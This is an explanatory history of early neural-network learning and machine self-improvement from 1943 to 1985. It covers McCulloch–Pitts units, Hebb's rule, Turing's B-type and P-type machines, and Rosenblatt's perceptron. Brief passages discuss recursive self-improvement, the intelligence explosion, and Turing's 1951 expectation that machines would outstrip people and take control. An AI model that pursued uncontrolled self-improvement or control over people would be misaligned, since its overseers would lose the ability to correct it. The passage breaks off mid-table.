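# Learning Neural Networks and Machine Self-Improvement in Early AI Design, 1943–1985

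## The two ideas and the computers of the time

From the 1940s to the 1980s, some mathematicians, engineers and psychologists believed that a machine could become intelligent through training, without a programmer specifying each response. They proposed large networks of simple, similar artificial neurons whose connections would change in response to examples, rewards or corrections. Over the same decades, several people argued that a sufficiently capable machine would improve itself or design machines better than itself. Some, including the British statistician I. J. Good, held both views.

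Learning neural networks and machine self-improvement do not depend on each other. A network can learn to tell one letter from another without being able to change how it learns, and a program with no neurons in it can rewrite its own instructions. The ideas are related because learning is already a modest case of a machine changing itself, and people disagreed from the start about how far that change could go.

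### The threshold unit

The artificial neuron in most of these proposals goes back to Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) starts from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or stays silent. They treated each firing as a statement that is true or false at a given moment, which let them describe a whole network in formal logic.

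McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions where other neurons reach it) receive signals within a short interval. A single signal at an inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. Only the delay at the synapse matters, so time moves in equal steps. They also assumed that the wiring never changes.

Later writers usually put the same device in arithmetic. A threshold unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, computes

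y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two connections, and θ is the threshold. McCulloch and Pitts did not use weights as such, but they let one neuron form several synapses on another, which is equivalent to a whole-number weight. A negative weight is a milder version of their veto. They proved that either kind of inhibition can replace the other if neurons can be added and the delay can change.

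Take a unit with θ = 2. Three choices of weights give three different logical functions:

| x₁ | x₂ | weights 2 and 2: "either" | weights 1 and 1: "both" | weights 2 and −1: "first but not second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit and its threshold are the same in all three columns, and only the connection strengths, or weights, differ. A procedure that changes the weights can therefore change what a network does.

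McCulloch and Pitts showed how to join such units into a net for any logical condition on recent inputs, as long as the condition is false when every input is silent. Their worked example was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it stays there. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They assembled a net piece by piece to meet both conditions. They also remarked, with little proof, that a net with a tape and the means to read and write it can compute exactly what a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised model of a computer, can compute. Such a net was therefore no weaker in principle than a digital computer.

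All of this was designed by hand. Learning seemed to be a problem for the theory, which assumed fixed wiring, because it permanently changes a nervous system. McCulloch and Pitts considered a connection that has no effect until its signal arrives at the same moment as the receiving neuron fires, and that works from then on. They proved that a fixed net containing a loop can imitate such a connection. In their formula, a neuron always responds to input 2, but responds to input 1 only if the two inputs have at some time occurred together. Activity that circulates endlessly in the loop stores the record of that event. They did not claim that brains work this way. They wrote that real learning survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, and they took it to be a lasting physical change.

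### Hebb's rule and the cell assembly

Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, proposed what that change might be. In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) began by asking why some patients still did well on intelligence tests after surgeons had removed large pieces of their brains. One man scored 160 or higher after losing a prefrontal lobe. Hebb concluded that a concept, once formed, cannot be located in any single cell or pathway.

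Hebb's learning postulate is that if neuron A repeatedly takes part in firing neuron B, some growth or metabolic change makes A more effective at firing B. He thought the most likely mechanism was an enlargement of the contact between the two cells, but admitted that there was no direct evidence for this. He did not claim that the general idea was new. The popular summary, that neurons which fire together become linked, omits the requirement that A help cause B's firing.

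Hebb gave no formula. The usual later version adds to each weight an amount proportional to the input multiplied by the output, Δw = ηxy, where η sets the size of the step. *The Hebb Legacy*, an account of his influence, describes the rule as the most basic learning algorithm for the weights of artificial networks. If the unit above has θ = 2, a weight of 0 on input 1 and a weight of 2 on input 2, only input 2 can make it fire at first. When both inputs are switched on together with η = 1, the unit fires because of input 2, and the weight on input 1 rises to 1. A second pairing raises it to 2, and input 1 can then fire the unit on its own. Similarly, a dog salivates at the sound of a bell after the bell has sounded often enough with food.

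Hebb built a larger structure, the cell assembly, from the postulate. When a stimulus recurs many times, the cells it excites strengthen their connections with one another. Eventually they form a group that can stay active for perhaps half a second or a second after the stimulus has gone. He compared the group to an irregular three-dimensional lattice in which many routes do the same job, so damage to some of them need not stop the whole group from working. One assembly can set off another, and Hebb took thought to be a chain of such events. His book therefore explained how a local rule about two cells could lead to something like an idea, but the intermediate steps rested on statistical plausibility, and nobody had yet observed an assembly forming in an animal or a machine.

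Hebb's rule, as he stated it, only strengthens connections. In the example, further pairings increase both weights without limit, and in a large network growing excitation can spread until every unit is firing. Milner (1957) therefore added inhibition to the theory, arguing that without it the network would settle either fully on or fully off. Hebb had left inhibition out at a time when many physiologists doubted that it existed as a separate process.

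### Programming a response and learning it

Suppose someone wants a machine to report whether a drawing shows a circle or a square. To write a program for this, a programmer has to find a rule that separates the two, such as a test for corners, and write it out as instructions. If the rule fails on a smudged drawing, the programmer must work out why and write a better one. A trainer who knows which drawings are circles can instead teach the machine from examples, even without knowing a rule that separates them from squares. The trainer shows the machine many drawings and, after each response, supplies the right answer or a reward or punishment. A fixed procedure then adjusts the weights.

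This made learning attractive for tasks that people do easily but cannot explain, though it also has drawbacks. The finished skill consists of many numbers, none of which can be read as a rule. And when a network of hundreds of units gives a wrong answer, the learning method has to determine which connections were at fault, a problem now known as credit assignment. Hebb's rule does not solve it, because it strengthens whatever connections were active, whether or not the response was correct. A machine that learns by reinforcement, meaning a reward or punishment signal that makes the preceding behaviour more or less likely, does receive information about whether its response was good. But the signal applies to the whole response, so the machine still has to work out how much each part contributed.

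A learning machine still needs a programmer to choose its units, its wiring and the procedure for changing its weights. In nearly all the early learning machines, that procedure stayed as its designer had set it.

### Three forms of self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" meant very different things in the early claims, which are best compared by how much of itself each machine could change.

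- In parameter adjustment, the weakest form, a machine tunes numbers inside a program that stays fixed. An example is a checkers program that changes how heavily it counts an extra piece when it compares positions.
- In program self-modification a machine changes its own instructions, rules or learning method. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could alter the heuristics (rules of thumb) that guided its own search.
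- In successor design, the strongest form, a machine designs a new and better machine, as in the "intelligence explosion" that Good in 1965 expected once machines could design better machines.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not count the weakest form as self-improvement. It classes the learning networks and the checkers program of the 1950s as advanced learning systems instead, because their learning algorithms never changed. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the early writers harder to follow, since much of what they could demonstrate was parameter adjustment. The other two forms can also overlap on an ordinary computer, because a program that writes a complete replacement for itself has both modified its instructions and designed a successor.

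Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises a system's ability to make further improvements. If a machine designs a successor that does arithmetic ten times faster but is no better at designing machines, the recursion stops after one step. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification, which is based on this distinction. At the lowest level, a program alters its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. At the next, a system improves within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. At the top level, a system gets better at improving. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level.

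Before 1985, Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", and other writers wrote of self-improvement. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came into use in the 2000s through the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, although accounts differ on the year. Zhang and colleagues credit his writings of 2001 and 2007 with codifying the concept. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a dated list of terms with quotations, attributes the phrase to a chapter that Yudkowsky published in 2007. His wording was not yet settled in 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed "self-improvement, recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons an AI might quickly pass the human level. Neither account rules out an earlier use by someone else.

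### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) included both learning networks and self-improvement in a short list of research topics in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. The other two proposers were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. The four conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

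In their 1955 Dartmouth proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon listed seven aspects of the artificial intelligence problem. Under the third, "Neuron Nets", they asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. They credited McCulloch and Pitts, among others, with considerable work on this, but judged that the results so far were partial and that the problem needed more theory. The fifth aspect, self-improvement, takes up three sentences. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserved further study, and that the question could probably be studied in the abstract as well. They named no scheme and drew no connection between self-improvement and neuron nets, even though two of the four had worked on both networks and computers. Minsky had built a machine that simulated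 learning in nerve nets, and Rochester had simulated such nets to test theories in neurophysiology.

In the first item, they conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". The main obstacle, in their view, was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. They gave no figures to support this judgement.

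### What a computer of the 1950s could hold

Rochester had shared responsibility for designing the IBM 701, which the proposal describes as a large-scale computer in wide use. IBM rated it at about 16,000 additions or 2,200 multiplications a second. Its fast memory held 2,048 words of 36 binary digits each, and customers could double that. The IBM 704, which followed in the mid-1950s, had a more reliable memory of up to 32,768 words and could do about 12,000 additions a second on numbers with fractional parts.

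Memory was the first limit on a network's size. If every unit connects to every unit, itself included, n units need n² weights. At one word per weight, 45 units nearly filled the basic 701, leaving almost no room for the program that ran them, and 181 units filled the largest 704. A programmer could fit more units by packing several small weights into one word or by connecting each unit to only a few others. Speed was a smaller problem at this size. The 701 took an eighth of a second to do one addition for each of 2,000 weights, and fetching, testing and storing the numbers made the total time several times longer.

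Hebb put the number of brain cells at about nine billion, roughly a tenth of the modern count, and cited an estimate of 1,300 synaptic contacts on a single nerve cell of the spinal cord. If that cell were typical, the brain would have about 12 trillion connections, enough to fill the memories of more than 350 million of the largest 704s. The Dartmouth ranking of the obstacles therefore suits some approaches better than others. A program that reasons by explicit rules can do something interesting in a few thousand words of memory, and for that approach the shortage of good programs may well have been the greater obstacle. A designer who expected intelligence to come from large numbers of neurons ran out of machine capacity almost at once, and had to either argue from very small networks or build the units and connections in hardware.

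## Turing's trainable networks and the child machine, 1948–1951

McCulloch and Pitts designed every connection of their nets by hand. In 1948 Alan Turing proposed connecting simple units at random and training the network until it did something useful. He called these networks "unorganised machines" in *Intelligent machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had been the chief architect of a planned computer, the Automatic Computing Engine. In a letter to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, he said he was more interested in modelling the brain's action than in the computer's practical uses.

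Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) judge in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* that Turing was probably the first person to consider building computers from neuron-like elements connected largely at random. But his report had almost no influence. Teuscher and Sanchez write in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas* that Sir Charles Darwin, who ran the laboratory, dismissed it as a "schoolboy essay", and it remained unpublished until 1968. Hebb's 1949 book does not mention it, and Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known learning network of the 1950s, seems never to have heard of it.

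Turing thought that an infant's cortex was an unorganised machine, which training then organised. The idea appealed to him partly because a few genes could specify a random network far more easily than a finished one.

### The A-type machine

Turing called the simplest unorganised machine an A-type. It consists of N identical units, each with two inputs. For each unit, the builder picks two units at random and connects their outputs to its inputs. A central clock sends out pulses, and at every pulse, or "moment", all the units change state together.

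Each unit is in state 0 or 1. Its new state is

1 − (first input × second input),

using the states of the two inputs one moment earlier. The unit is therefore 0 only if both inputs were 1. Logicians call this operation NAND, short for "not and". A threshold unit does the same thing if both of its weights are −1 and its threshold is −1.

NAND units alone can compute any logical function, so some A-type exists for each one. Turing regarded a randomly wired A-type as about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons, and he wanted to find out how such machines behave when they contain many units. But an A-type's wiring determines what it computes, and that wiring is fixed, so a trainer has nothing to adjust.

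### A connection that training can switch off

Turing's B-type machine solves this by putting a switch in every connection. He made each switch from three more NAND units so that the machine would still use only one kind of part.

Two of the three units feed each other, and each inverts the other's signal. If one is at 1, the other is at 0, and both stay as they are. The pair therefore stores one binary digit, much as the circulating loop of McCulloch and Pitts keeps a record that an event has occurred. The third unit receives this stored digit and the signal travelling along the connection.

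- If the stored digit is 1, the switch is on, and the third unit passes on the opposite of the signal.
- If the stored digit is 0, the switch is off, and the third unit sends 1 whatever the signal is.

When one input to a NAND unit is a constant 1, the output depends only on the other input, so turning the switch off has the same effect as cutting the connection. An outside agent can change the stored digit by sending a signal into the pair. Turing described training as "appropriate interference, mimicking education".

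Suppose a unit receives two signals, x₁ and x₂, each through its own switch. When x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and both switches are on, the switches invert the signals to 0 and 1. The unit applies NAND to these and gives 1. If the trainer now turns off the first switch, it sends 1 instead of 0, so the unit receives 1 and 1 and gives 0. The four possible settings give these results:

| x₁ | x₂ | both switches on | only first on | only second on | both off |
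|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With both switches on, the unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. With one on, it copies that switch's input, and with both off it always outputs 0. The wiring is the same in all four cases, so a trainer can change what the machine does by changing only the switches.

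### The claim that a B-type can do any job

Turing claimed that B-types with suitable initial settings and enough units "will do any required job, given sufficient time". He based this on the more specific claim that some choice of settings would turn a large enough B-type into a universal machine with a limited store. A universal machine can imitate any other computing machine from a description of it. He wrote that a formal proof might be of some interest, but left it out as too far from his main argument.

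Copeland and Proudfoot found that both claims are false for the B-type as Turing defined it. They suggest trying to design a B-type that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This fails because, as Teuscher and Sanchez explain, a NAND unit together with its two switches amounts to an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The table above shows this, as each column combines the inputs by "or", copies one of them or ignores both.

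Adding more units does not help. If each unit can only detect whether at least one of its inputs is 1, a network of them can only detect whether at least one of some larger set of inputs is 1. Such a network cannot compute exclusive-or, which must give 0 when both inputs are 1. A B-type network also cannot detect whether both inputs are 1, although a single threshold unit can.

Copeland and Proudfoot propose repairing the B-type by putting two switches in a row in every connection. If both are on, the second undoes the inversion made by the first, so the original signal arrives and the unit computes NAND again. A trainer can then set up a repaired B-type to compute anything an A-type can.

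Exclusive-or, for example, takes four NAND units. The first combines x₁ and x₂. The second combines x₁ with the output of the first, the third combines x₂ with that same output, and the fourth combines the outputs of the second and third. If both inputs are 1, the first unit gives 0, the second and third give 1, and the fourth gives 0, as exclusive-or requires. The four units have eight connections, each with two switches of three units, so the whole machine has 52 units. Teuscher and Sanchez reduce the total to 36 by replacing one switch in each connection with a single inverting unit.

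Timing is also a difficulty, because every unit delays its signal by one moment and signals that take different routes arrive at different times. Turing did not discuss how to synchronize them. Copeland and Proudfoot describe the now usual solution of holding the inputs constant until all the units have settled, and only then reading the output. This takes nine moments in the 52-unit machine.

The flaw is less damaging to the proposal than it might seem. Turing's main idea was that training could organise a random network by changing its connections, and a small change to the switch corrects his claim about what such a network can compute. But even the corrected claim is only that good settings exist.

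### No training method and no computer

Turing had no procedure for finding the right switch settings. In the two-input example, a trainer can see which switch is wrong, but a B-type with 100 main units has 200 connections, each with a switch, giving about 10⁶⁰ possible combinations. A trainer who sees only that the answer is wrong cannot tell which switches to change, which is the credit assignment problem. Turing treated the search for training methods as a central task.

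Copeland and Proudfoot attribute the success of later training methods to weights, or to an equivalent such as variable thresholds. A training method can change a weight slightly and, if the result improves a little, change it again. A switch in a B-type allows only what they call a "savage all-or-nothing shift". Turing seems not to have considered weights.

Turing planned to study the problem by simulation. A general-purpose computer could simulate any unorganised machine, and a programmer could include a definite "teaching policy" in the simulation. The experimenter would let the program run for a good while, then break in, like a school inspector, to see what progress it had made. Modern researchers train networks in much the same way.

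When Turing wrote the report, in July and August 1948, the only electronic stored-program computer was a small prototype at Manchester, which had run its first program that June. Its main store held 1,024 binary digits. A B-type with 100 main units has 700 units in all, including its switches, so their states alone would have filled most of the store, before counting the wiring or the program. Turing therefore worked with "paper machines", following the rules by hand. He later had a much better computer at Manchester, but by then his interests had shifted, and he used it to model biological growth. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at MIT ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network in 1954, the year Turing died.

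Others simulated Turing's networks only decades later. The web page *Unorganized machines and the brain* shows a B-type that counts to ten and starts again, as a 1 travels around the network. This network only has to copy values, which the original B-type can do. The page also shows a network with added structures for input and training that computes both OR and exclusive-or. That result is compatible with the flaw if the additions include connections without switches, because an unswitched connection restores the NAND operation.

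Teuscher and Sanchez tried to train a network of 100 nodes, using their repaired connections, to recognise twenty patterns of 16 × 16 dots, each showing an X or an O. In place of a teacher they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the better ones. It worked on 50 networks at a time and scored each by how many patterns it classified correctly. For the first 200 generations the algorithm changed only the wiring, with every switch on. Then they held the wiring constant and let the algorithm change only the switches.

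This combination succeeded. They concluded that the initial wiring mattered at least as much as the later training, and that training usually failed if the wiring was poor. This counts against Turing's hope that training could start from almost any random network, at least for networks of this size. In their wider series of experiments, they could solve only the simpler classification problems in a reasonable time. They also scored the networks on the same twenty patterns that guided the search, so the experiment did not test whether a trained network would recognise a new X.

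In his 1948 report, Turing suggested evolution and the way people learn from one another as models for such searches. Bull (2012) used both to design unorganised machines, including some whose units do not share a clock.

### Training by pleasure and pain

Turing's teaching experiments used a different device, the P-type machine. It is a modified Turing machine without a tape, rather than a network of neurons, and it has two special inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing hoped that working with it would lead him to general methods of training.

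A P-type is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has an action and an entry that helps determine the next state. The entry can be uncertain (U), tentative (T0 or T1) or definite (D0 or D1). If it is uncertain, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random and records it as tentative. To find the next state, the machine doubles the present state's number, adds 1 if the entry is T1 or D1, and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of states. A pleasure stimulus makes all tentative entries definite, while a pain stimulus makes them uncertain again.

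Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified example with five states and two actions, A and B. Suppose the machine starts in state 2.

1. In state 2 it performs B. The entry is D0, and twice 2 is 4, so it goes to state 4.
2. In state 4 it performs A. The entry is uncertain, so the machine picks at random. Suppose it picks 0 and writes T0. Twice 4 is 8, which leaves 3 on division by 5, so it goes to state 3.
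3. In state 3 it performs B. The entry is T1. Twice 3 plus 1 is 7, which leaves 2, so it returns to state 2.

The table shows the entries before and after this round, and what the trainer's signal then does to them:

| State | Action | Entry at the start | After one round | After pleasure | After pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | U | U | U | U |
| 2 | B | D0 | D0 | D0 | D0 |
| 3 | B | T1 | T1 | D1 | U |
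| 4 | A | U | T0 | D0 | U |
| 5 | B | D1 | D1 | D1 | D1 |

After pain, the machine will choose again at random when it next reaches states 3 and 4. After pleasure, it will repeat states 2, 4 and 3 forever, because pain cannot cancel a definite entry.

The example also shows how easily a trainer can make a mistake. Suppose the trainer wants the machine to perform A all the time and gives pleasure in step 2, as soon as A appears. The machine has already written T0 for state 4, so the pleasure fixes that entry, which leads away from A. It also fixes the entry for state 3, which had nothing to do with A. From then on the machine performs A only once in every three steps, and no later signal can correct it. If it had picked 1 in state 4, it would have stayed there and performed A every time, since twice 4 plus 1 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 4. A trainer who cannot see the table finds out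 which entry the machine picked only from its next action, after the pleasure has made the entry permanent.

Turing thought that training could probably turn a P-type into a universal machine, but not easily. He succeeded on paper after giving it an external memory, a tape that the machine could move along and whose symbols it could change. But his method required considerable intelligence from the trainer, and he called the result "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not enough like the way people really teach a child.

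### The child machine and the estimates of 1950

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a plan for building an intelligent machine that centred on education. The paper is best known for the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions.

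He supported this with rough estimates. Published figures for the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he inclined to the lower end. He thought most of this capacity held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits. His figure of 10⁹ was about 850 times the largest memory of the IBM 704, which held about 1.2 million digits a few years later. He did not expect to need greater speed, because the parts of existing computers that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

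Programming was the harder part. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That is about 1.1 billion digits if they worked every day of the year. He concluded that a faster method was desirable, and he wanted to avoid writing most of the program. The Dartmouth proposers later hoped to overcome the same obstacle with better programs.

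Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and have a teacher educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and hoped that the mechanism would be fairly easy to program. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first child machine was unlikely to be a good one, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, and hoped that it would be much faster because the experimenter could choose which changes to try. The machine would have no part in designing its successors.

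Turing said he had taught one child machine "a few things", but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to be a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify this machine as a P-type.

Turing also saw a limit to what reward and punishment can do. If a teacher has no other means of communication, each reward or punishment conveys at most one binary digit. A teacher who gave one signal every second, day and night, would need about 32 years to convey 10⁹ binary digits. Turing therefore wanted a second channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey this language, and would then need far fewer of them. But someone would still have to get the machine to understand orders in the first place.

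*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is a BBC radio discussion between Turing, Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing said that he had tried to teach a machine a simple operation, and that it needed a great deal of teaching before he got any results. When Newman asked about a contest in which the interrogator could ask anything, Turing thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance.

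### Self-altering programs and the critical size

The B-type and the P-type show only the weakest form of self-improvement, because training flips switches or fills in a table but never changes the rule that turns pain into a cancelled entry. Turing expected digital computers to go further. In a 1947 lecture in London, he had imagined a computer that could modify its own instructions until they had changed beyond recognition, while still doing worthwhile calculations.

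Turing repeated the idea in 1950, in answer to the objection that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a computer might help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". This is program self-modification, though Turing did not describe a program that did it. He also addressed the apparent paradox that a learning machine's rules can change even though they are supposed to determine everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, which implies that some part of the machine always remains as its designer left it. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while the laws made under it change.

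Turing came closer to the idea of runaway growth when he compared minds to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, the disturbance it causes dies away. In a pile above that size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical: an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical, and a single idea may lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

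Turing gave no formula, but the comparison has simple mathematics behind it. If each idea leads on average to k further ideas, one idea leads in the end to

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

ideas in total. When k is below 1 this sum equals 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for k = 0.5 and 10 for k = 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 new ideas. A small difference in k around 1 therefore separates a machine that soon falls silent from one that keeps going.

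Turing used the comparison to answer an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. The comparison illustrates how a machine could produce much more than anyone put into it. It does not establish that a machine can reach the critical point, or that a bigger store would get it there, and Turing said that this passage did not claim to be a convincing argument. The comparison also differs from recursive self-improvement, because k stays the same in the formula, and a supercritical mind has more and more ideas without necessarily becoming better at having them.

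In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) considered what would happen if such machines existed and again proposed to educate one by experience. He wanted a schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings to teach it, while a mechanic kept it running and could return it to an earlier state if something went wrong. Separating these roles would prevent the mechanic from putting the answers into the machine by hand.

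Turing thought it probable that, once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, so they would not lose what they had learned, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The public already knew stories of this kind. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes mid-1940s newspapers expressing fears that the new "electronic brains" would become "the monster in control".

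In another BBC talk the same year, Turing said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, but he did not claim it would come soon. The thousand years cover the time until thinking machines arrive, while "not long" refers to the time after that, for which he gave no figure. Neither of his reasons requires a machine to change its own design. I. J. Good, whose "intelligence explosion" does depend on machines designing machines, had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war.

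## Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1957–1962

Farley and Clark simulated neural networks at MIT in 1954, using a training method and a suitable computer, both of which Turing had lacked. They connected up to 128 threshold units at random and gave each connection a weight that the training procedure could adjust, where Turing had used a switch. They found that a trained network could still do its task after they destroyed up to a tenth of its units at random. Hebb had tried to explain this kind of resilience in patients with brain damage.

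Farley and Clark also studied how a network trained on some patterns responds to others. A new pattern that resembles a familiar one excites many of the same units, so its signals pass through many of the same adjusted connections and tend to produce the same response. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Frank Rosenblatt (1962) called this mechanism "essentially identical to that found in simple perceptrons". Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, used the name "perceptron" for a family of learning networks that he had begun to develop in 1957. Copeland and Proudfoot add that Farley and Clark's training procedure was similar to those Rosenblatt later investigated. Rosenblatt's own contributions were a mathematical theory of what such networks can learn and a machine built to do the learning.

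Rosenblatt began with the question of how the brain stores memories. Experiments by the psychologist Karl Lashley and others had suggested that memories are spread widely through the cortex. One popular hypothesis was that the brain stores coded images of what it has sensed. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) pointed out that if this were true, anyone who knew the code could in principle reconstruct an organism's memories from its nervous system, much as a photographer develops a negative. He preferred the hypothesis that experience changes the connections between neurons, so that a familiar stimulus leads to the right response without any stored picture. He presented the resulting theory as a bridge between biophysics and psychology, because it allowed him to predict learning curves from the properties of neurons.

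McCulloch and Pitts had started with a function and designed a network to compute it. Rosenblatt thought this method was a poor guide to the brain, because the brain's fine wiring seemed random within broad limits and a single wrong connection could disable some designed networks. He instead set statistical rules for wiring a network and worked out how well a typical network built by those rules would learn. Large networks seemed feasible to him partly because nobody had to get every connection right in advance.

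### Three kinds of unit

The basic perceptron has three layers.

- Sensory units respond to the environment. In a perceptron that sees, each is a light detector on an artificial retina.
- Association units are threshold units. Each receives signals from several sensory units, some of which excite it and some of which inhibit it. The builder usually chooses these connections at random, and they do not change.
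- A response unit adds up the weights of the connections from all the active association units. It outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training changes only these weights.

For example, an association unit with a threshold of 2 might have excitatory connections from cells 3 and 17 of the retina and an inhibitory connection from cell 40, each of strength 1. The unit becomes active only when a picture lights up cells 3 and 17 and leaves cell 40 dark. A few hundred such random features can together distinguish many pictures, even though no one would choose this one to recognise a letter.

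Rosenblatt proved that a network of this form can in principle divide the possible pictures on a retina into any two classes. His proof gives each picture its own association unit, which responds only to that picture and has an output weight of +1 or −1, depending on the picture's class. He called this solution uneconomical. A retina of 400 on-off cells can show 2⁴⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10¹²⁰, so the practical question was how much a perceptron could do with far fewer units.

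The Mark I perceptron, built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had 400 photocells in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 association units and 8 response units. Each response was +1 or −1, so the eight together could distinguish 256 classes. An electric motor adjusted each weight by turning a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose position stored the weight. Experimenters could change the wiring by hand on a large patch panel. Charles Wightman and Francis Martin did most of the engineering, and John Hay ran the experiments. According to a Lehigh University library exhibit about the book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, the Mark I is generally considered the first dedicated artificial intelligence computer. Minsky's machine for simulating nerve nets was older, however. The Smithsonian Institution has held the Mark I since 1967.

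### The error-correction rule

Rosenblatt's most successful training procedure changes the weights only when the perceptron makes a mistake. The trainer shows it a stimulus and compares its response with the required one. If they differ, the weight of every connection that carried a signal changes by a fixed amount in the direction of the required response. The other weights stay the same because their connections did not contribute to the response.

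The same rule can train a single threshold unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, including its threshold. If d is the required output and y the actual output, each weight changes by

Δw = (d − y)x,

and the threshold θ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, −(d − y). The threshold therefore behaves like a weight, with its sign reversed, on an extra input that is always on.

Suppose a trainer wants the unit to compute logical OR. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, and the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least θ. The trainer goes through the four cases in order:

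| Round | x₁, x₂ | Required | Weighted sum | θ | Output | w₁, w₂, θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, wrong | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, 1, 0 |
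| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, wrong | 1, 1, 1 |
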